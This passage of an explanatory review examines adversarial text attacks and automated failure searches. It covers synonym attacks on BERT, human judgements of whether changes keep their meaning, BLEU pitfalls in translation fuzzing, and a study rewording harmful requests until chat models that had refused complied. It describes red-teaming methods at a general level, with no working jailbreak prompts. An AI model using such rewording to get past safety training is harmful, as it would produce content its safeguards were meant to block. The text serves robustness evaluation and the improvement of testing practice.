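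LEST also prunes candidates, but without using their scores or querying the target. It discards ungrammatical texts and near-duplicates, then selects a varied set. A loose variety requirement would have kept 11,081 prompts. Moshood and colleagues chose a stricter one and then checked that most of the prompts were still harmful, which left 1,836. They sent these to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Three automated judges, deciding by majority vote, found 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with a reworded one. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of them, or 6%. In 159 cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so answering wasn't a failure. In many others, the model hadn't really complied.

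In a sample of 150 rewordings taken before the judges selected among them, 89% preserved the harmful intent, compared with only 28% of the prompts behind the 312 apparent failures. A model is more likely to answer a prompt that has become harmless, so selecting apparent failures also selects prompts that no longer test what they were meant to. An adaptive search would then build on those prompts in later rounds.

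The 19 confirmed failures still contradicted six of the nine developer claims that the prompts could test in this way. Counting the original requests, the two models answered 3,866 prompts, or about 200 for each confirmed failure. An adaptive search might need fewer prompts per failure, but STELLAR's failure counts don't establish this because people didn't check each failure. Moshood and colleagues mention attacks on safety training that prune unpromising prompts, but they don't test whether pruning helps. None of these studies tests whether annealing helps.

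A fixed set of prompts also makes it easier to compare models. Both models received the same 1,836 prompts, so a difference in confirmed failures can't come from a luckier search against one of them. Developers can run the set again on the next version. But if the set reveals no failure, that only means none of these particular rewordings worked, so Moshood and colleagues report "no counterexample observed" instead of calling the claim verified.

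## Checking that a found text is a real failure

A search program selects text using only its objective score and constraints, so it can return text that satisfies both without being a real failure. Often the quickest way to lower a model's confidence that a film review is positive is to make the review less positive, for instance by changing "good" to "bad". If the constraints allow that swap, the program will rank it above a true synonym because it lowers the score more. When the predicted label flips, the program records a failure, even though the model has classified the new text correctly.

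A stronger search is more likely to return an invalid text, because it tests more candidates and so has more chances to find one that passes the constraints without being a valid rewording. Suppose the model handles every valid rewording of a text correctly. A weak search reports no failure, which is the right answer, but a thorough one may return an invalid text and count it as a failure. Part of the stronger search's higher success rate may therefore consist of invalid texts, and we can't tell how large that part is from the rate alone.

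### Four attacks judged by people

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested whether the word changes made by adversarial attacks preserve meaning. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT on 1,000 news articles and 1,000 Yelp reviews. They then showed people 100 word changes from each attack, with some of the surrounding text. For each change, five people rated how strongly they agreed that it preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

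| Attack | Success, news | Success, Yelp | Average rating | Changes rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 1.85 | 3% |

Most adversarial texts contain several changes, and Hauser and colleagues call a text valid only if every change in it is valid. If $p$ is the share of valid changes and $q_i$ is the share of texts with $i$ changes, then

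$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i q_i\, p^i$$

Each change TextFooler makes has a 24% chance of being valid, so a text with two changes has a 5.8% chance and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaging over the actual numbers of changes gives the share of successful attacks that were valid: about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks don't preserve meaning is based on these averages.

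That figure is an estimate, because nobody rated whole texts. The formula treats the changes in a text as independent. If a quarter of the texts had only good replacements and the rest had none, 25% of texts with three changes would be valid, but the formula would give 1.6%. Hauser and colleagues believe their estimate is too high, since people are less likely to accept a text with several changes. The true share could be higher or lower, but three quarters of even TextFooler's changes failed, so most of the texts were probably invalid.

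The attacks also exploited BERT's trouble with rare words, which is a real weakness but a narrower one than an inability to handle synonyms. On the news articles, the median word that TextFooler removed had appeared 736 times in BERT's training texts, and the median word it inserted had appeared 18 times. Many of the inserted words were also more typical of another topic than of the correct one.

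The version of TextFooler that Hauser and colleagues tested compared each new text with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes could add up to a text very different from the original. When they compared every text with the original and kept the thresholds the same, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

They also tried a two-step defence. The first step trains BERT on extra texts in which some important words are replaced by neighbours in the word-vector space. The second step, post-processing, makes eight copies of each incoming text, replaces 40% of the words in each copy (leaving out stop words) with random neighbours, and adds up BERT's scores for the copies. On news, the training reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4%, and post-processing reduced it to 3.9%. Accuracy on unchanged texts fell by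 less than one percentage point. The success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack also ended below 5% on both datasets.

Those results make the defence look stronger than it is, for two reasons. Hauser and colleagues first gave PWWS and BERT-Attack a stricter word-similarity rule, which by itself cut BERT-Attack's success on news from 79.4% to 20.7%. They also applied the post-processing step only after the searches had finished, so the searches never queried it. The texts found this way were fragile, but a search against the whole defended system might find texts that survive post-processing more often. Hauser and colleagues expect such a search to be difficult but did not test it.

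Rejecting an invalid text doesn't show that the model is robust on that input, because the search stopped at its first success and might have found a valid text later. Searching under tighter constraints is a better test. With a minimum similarity of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for whole texts, TextFooler still succeeded against ordinary BERT on 7.5% of the news articles and 11.1% of the Yelp reviews.

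### What the attacks' designers can answer

Most of these attacks have similarity thresholds, and most of the papers introducing them include human ratings. The thresholds are a weak check. BAE required the highest sentence similarity of the four (0.936), yet its changes got the worst ratings. Few people took part in the early ratings. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports that two people rated TextFooler's texts, three rated BERT-Attack's and six rated PWWS's.

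*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people asked whether two passages are "similar" may say yes because they differ in only a few words. It recommends asking people to rate on a five-point scale whether the changes preserve the meaning, and requiring an average of at least 4 ("agree").

An attack on a sentiment classifier only has to preserve the sentiment. If a clumsy rewording is still obviously positive and the model classifies it as negative, the model is wrong. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether people still recognise the original sentiment, using 378 participants and nine attacks. Participants correctly labelled 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the adversarial ones. Because they also mislabelled 11.2% of the originals, the changes account for only about 17 percentage points of the 28.1% mislabelled after an attack, though the paper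 describes all 28.1% as texts that people would put in a different class.

People labelled 86% of the texts from the TextFooler attack correctly, which wasn't significantly different from the rate for the originals, but only 55% of those from BAE, barely better than chance. TextFooler's 86% is consistent with Hauser and colleagues' 4%, since a text can lose its exact meaning and keep its sentiment. A tester therefore has to decide whether the task requires the exact meaning, as translation does, or only the sentiment.

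The kind of search didn't determine whether an attack's texts were valid. Three of the nine attacks used evolutionary algorithms, and people correctly labelled 84%, 88% and 64% of the texts from those attacks. A powerful search can produce valid texts if its replacements and constraints are good enough.

Valid adversarial texts may be scarce. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people tried to fool a classifier by changing words by hand. They flipped the classifier's label in about half the cases, but other people judged that only 58% of those texts kept the intended sentiment.

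### Ratings from 2025 and 2026

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends BeamAttack, a beam search method, so that it can also delete words. The extended attack succeeded on 97% of texts across five tasks and three models. For each input, it collected several successful texts and kept the one closest in meaning to the original, as scored by a trained model called BLEURT.

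The adversarial texts had an average BLEURT score of 0.84 out of 1 when the task was fact-checking claims and the classifier had been trained to resist attacks. People then rated a sample that came almost entirely from this test, and judged that 7% of the texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. A changed claim may also have a different truth value, in which case the classifier could be right to change its answer. Fazla and colleagues attribute the changed meanings to replacements from a masked language model, and suspect that deletions caused much of the nonsense.

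Ratings of texts that fool large language models are harder to find, and according to *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), research on how people perceive adversarial text is still limited. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), on language models that review scientific papers, includes a human study of whether readers notice the changes. In one of its examples, BERT-Attack apparently changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". The new sentence reads well, so a reader looking for signs of tampering would probably miss that its meaning has been reversed. The closest check on current models is the study by Moshood and colleagues described earlier, in which reviewers confirmed only 6% of the apparent safety failures.

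Xiao and colleagues did not ask people to rate the texts BASFuzz produced. They prefer the share of words changed because it is more reproducible than human judgement. That is true, but the share doesn't measure whether a text's meaning changed.

### Correct translations that count as failures

Translation has a problem that classification doesn't. When the search changes a word in the source text, a faithful translation changes too, but the program still compares the new translation with the reference for the old text.

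Suppose the reference is "please park the vehicle behind the old factory before noon". The search replaces the German word for "vehicle" with the word for "car", a narrower term of the kind BASFuzz allows. The model correctly writes "car". Nine of the ten words still match, as do seven of nine two-word sequences, five of eight three-word sequences and three of seven four-word sequences:

$$\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\times\tfrac{7}{9}\times\tfrac{5}{8}\times\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.66$$

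A perfect translation has lost a third of its score. Now suppose the search also replaces the word for "factory" with a near-synonym, and the model correctly writes "plant". No sequence of four words matches any more, so the printed BLEU formula gives zero. Many programs avoid this by replacing the zero count with a small number. If that number is 0.1, the score is 0.1996 and the translation counts as a failure. If it is 0.5, the score is 0.30 and the translation passes. Xiao and colleagues don't specify which rule they used. (These are calculations from the formula, with an invented sentence.)

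Longer sentences are much less affected. Two separate changes in the middle of a 30-word output lower a perfect score only to about 0.82. But few translations start with a perfect score, and a small drop is enough to put one that starts at 0.25 below the threshold. False failures are therefore most likely for short texts and for texts that start just above the threshold.

BASFuzz can also change the instruction, so it could replace "English" in "Please translate the following German sentence into English" with a related term. If the model then translated into another language, it would be following the instruction, but its BLEU score would be close to zero.

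An input may also be below 0.2 before the search begins. Xiao and colleagues don't describe a rule for excluding such inputs, but GreedyFuzz's low success rates suggest that the tests included few of them.

Judging the output against the changed source fixes this problem. A translator can write a new reference, or a bilingual reader can judge the translation directly. In the example, editing two words of the reference brings the score back to 1.

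### What the quality measures miss

Replacing only a small share of the words can still change a text's meaning, as when "implicit" becomes "explicit". A perplexity check can catch an awkward substitution, such as "paragon" for "model", but it often misses an antonym that fits the sentence.

Grammar-checker counts show how many errors an attack added only when compared with counts for the unchanged inputs. Xiao and colleagues report 12.5 errors per text for BASFuzz but give no count for the unchanged inputs, though their ablation on Phi-4 allows a rough estimate. On the Czech inputs, plain beam search changed 9.3% of the words and left 15.4 errors per text, while the full method changed 3.6% and left 12.0. Extending a straight line through those two points to zero changed words gives about 10 errors per text, and averaging over all three languages also gives about 10. On this estimate, BASFuzz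 added only two or three errors per text.

Even the baseline of 10 may be mostly false alarms. The inputs combine an English instruction with text in another language, and Xiao and colleagues don't say which language they set the checker to. Dyrmishi and colleagues separate errors that are merely present from errors that the attack introduced, and only the introduced errors are evidence about the attack.

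### The smallest change

A found text may contain changes that weren't needed to cause the failure. Paul and colleagues point out that BASFuzz and similar methods don't search for the smallest change that causes a failure. A word that BASFuzz changed in the first round stays changed even if the later changes alone would have caused the failure.

Their own method looks for the closest failure by testing the closest rewordings first, but which rewordings are closest depends on how distance is measured. The average of two to three changed words reported earlier covers ten distance measures. When they measured distance by the number of edited words, the first failure had only 1.1 to 1.4 changed words on average.

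A small change can still be invalid. Paul and colleagues' rewordings of "replace a specified character with another character" include "replace a specified protagonist while another character". They keep such texts on purpose, because users also choose words badly. That is reasonable for measuring tolerance of poor wording, but a programmer given the reworded instruction might not write the right program either.

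Some classifier attacks already remove unneeded changes. SSPAttack and TextHoaxer, two similar methods that *Confidence Elicitation* uses for comparison, start from a heavily altered text that the model misclassifies and work back towards the original. The same clean-up can follow any search. The program restores one word at a time and keeps the restoration if the model still fails. For a text with five changes, this takes at most 14 queries, after which undoing any single remaining change would end the failure. Guaranteeing the smallest set of changes would mean testing all 30 smaller combinations.

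### A checking procedure

1. **Score the unchanged input.** Set aside every input on which the model already fails, and report how many there were.

2. **Repeat the query.** A model that samples its output at random may fail once by chance, and a long search gives it many chances. If harmless rewordings fail 5% of the time, 15 queries will produce at least one failure in 54% of searches. With 208 queries, BASFuzz's average per success on Phi-4, a failure rate of 0.5% is enough to produce one in 65% of searches. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Paul and colleagues describe repeating a query to check for this. Ten new queries for the original and ten for the changed text would add about 10% to BASFuzz's cost. The query that found the text shouldn't count, because the search selected it for failing.

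3. **Undo unnecessary changes.** Restore words one at a time as described above, then repeat the queries for the final text.

4. **Have people rate a random sample.** For a classifier, they should first label the changed text without seeing the original, mixed with unchanged texts to show how often people disagree with the official label anyway. They should then see both versions with the changes highlighted and judge whether the meaning is the same. For translation, bilingual raters should compare the output with the changed source. Raters need clear instructions and test questions: in Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. At the rates they paid in 2021, five ratings for each of 200 changes would cost about $100 before fees.

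5. **Report success before and after the checks.** Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 inputs and sets aside 50 that already fail. The search finds texts for 650 of the other 950, a success rate of 68%. Of these, 585 still fail when the tester repeats the queries, and raters accept 60% of a sample of 200. The estimated rate of real failures is then 585 × 0.60 / 950, or 37%, with a 95% range of about 33% to 41% from the sampling alone. (The numbers are invented.) When comparing two searches, the raters should judge texts from both without knowing which search produced them, because the one with the higher rate before the checks may have the lower rate afterwards.
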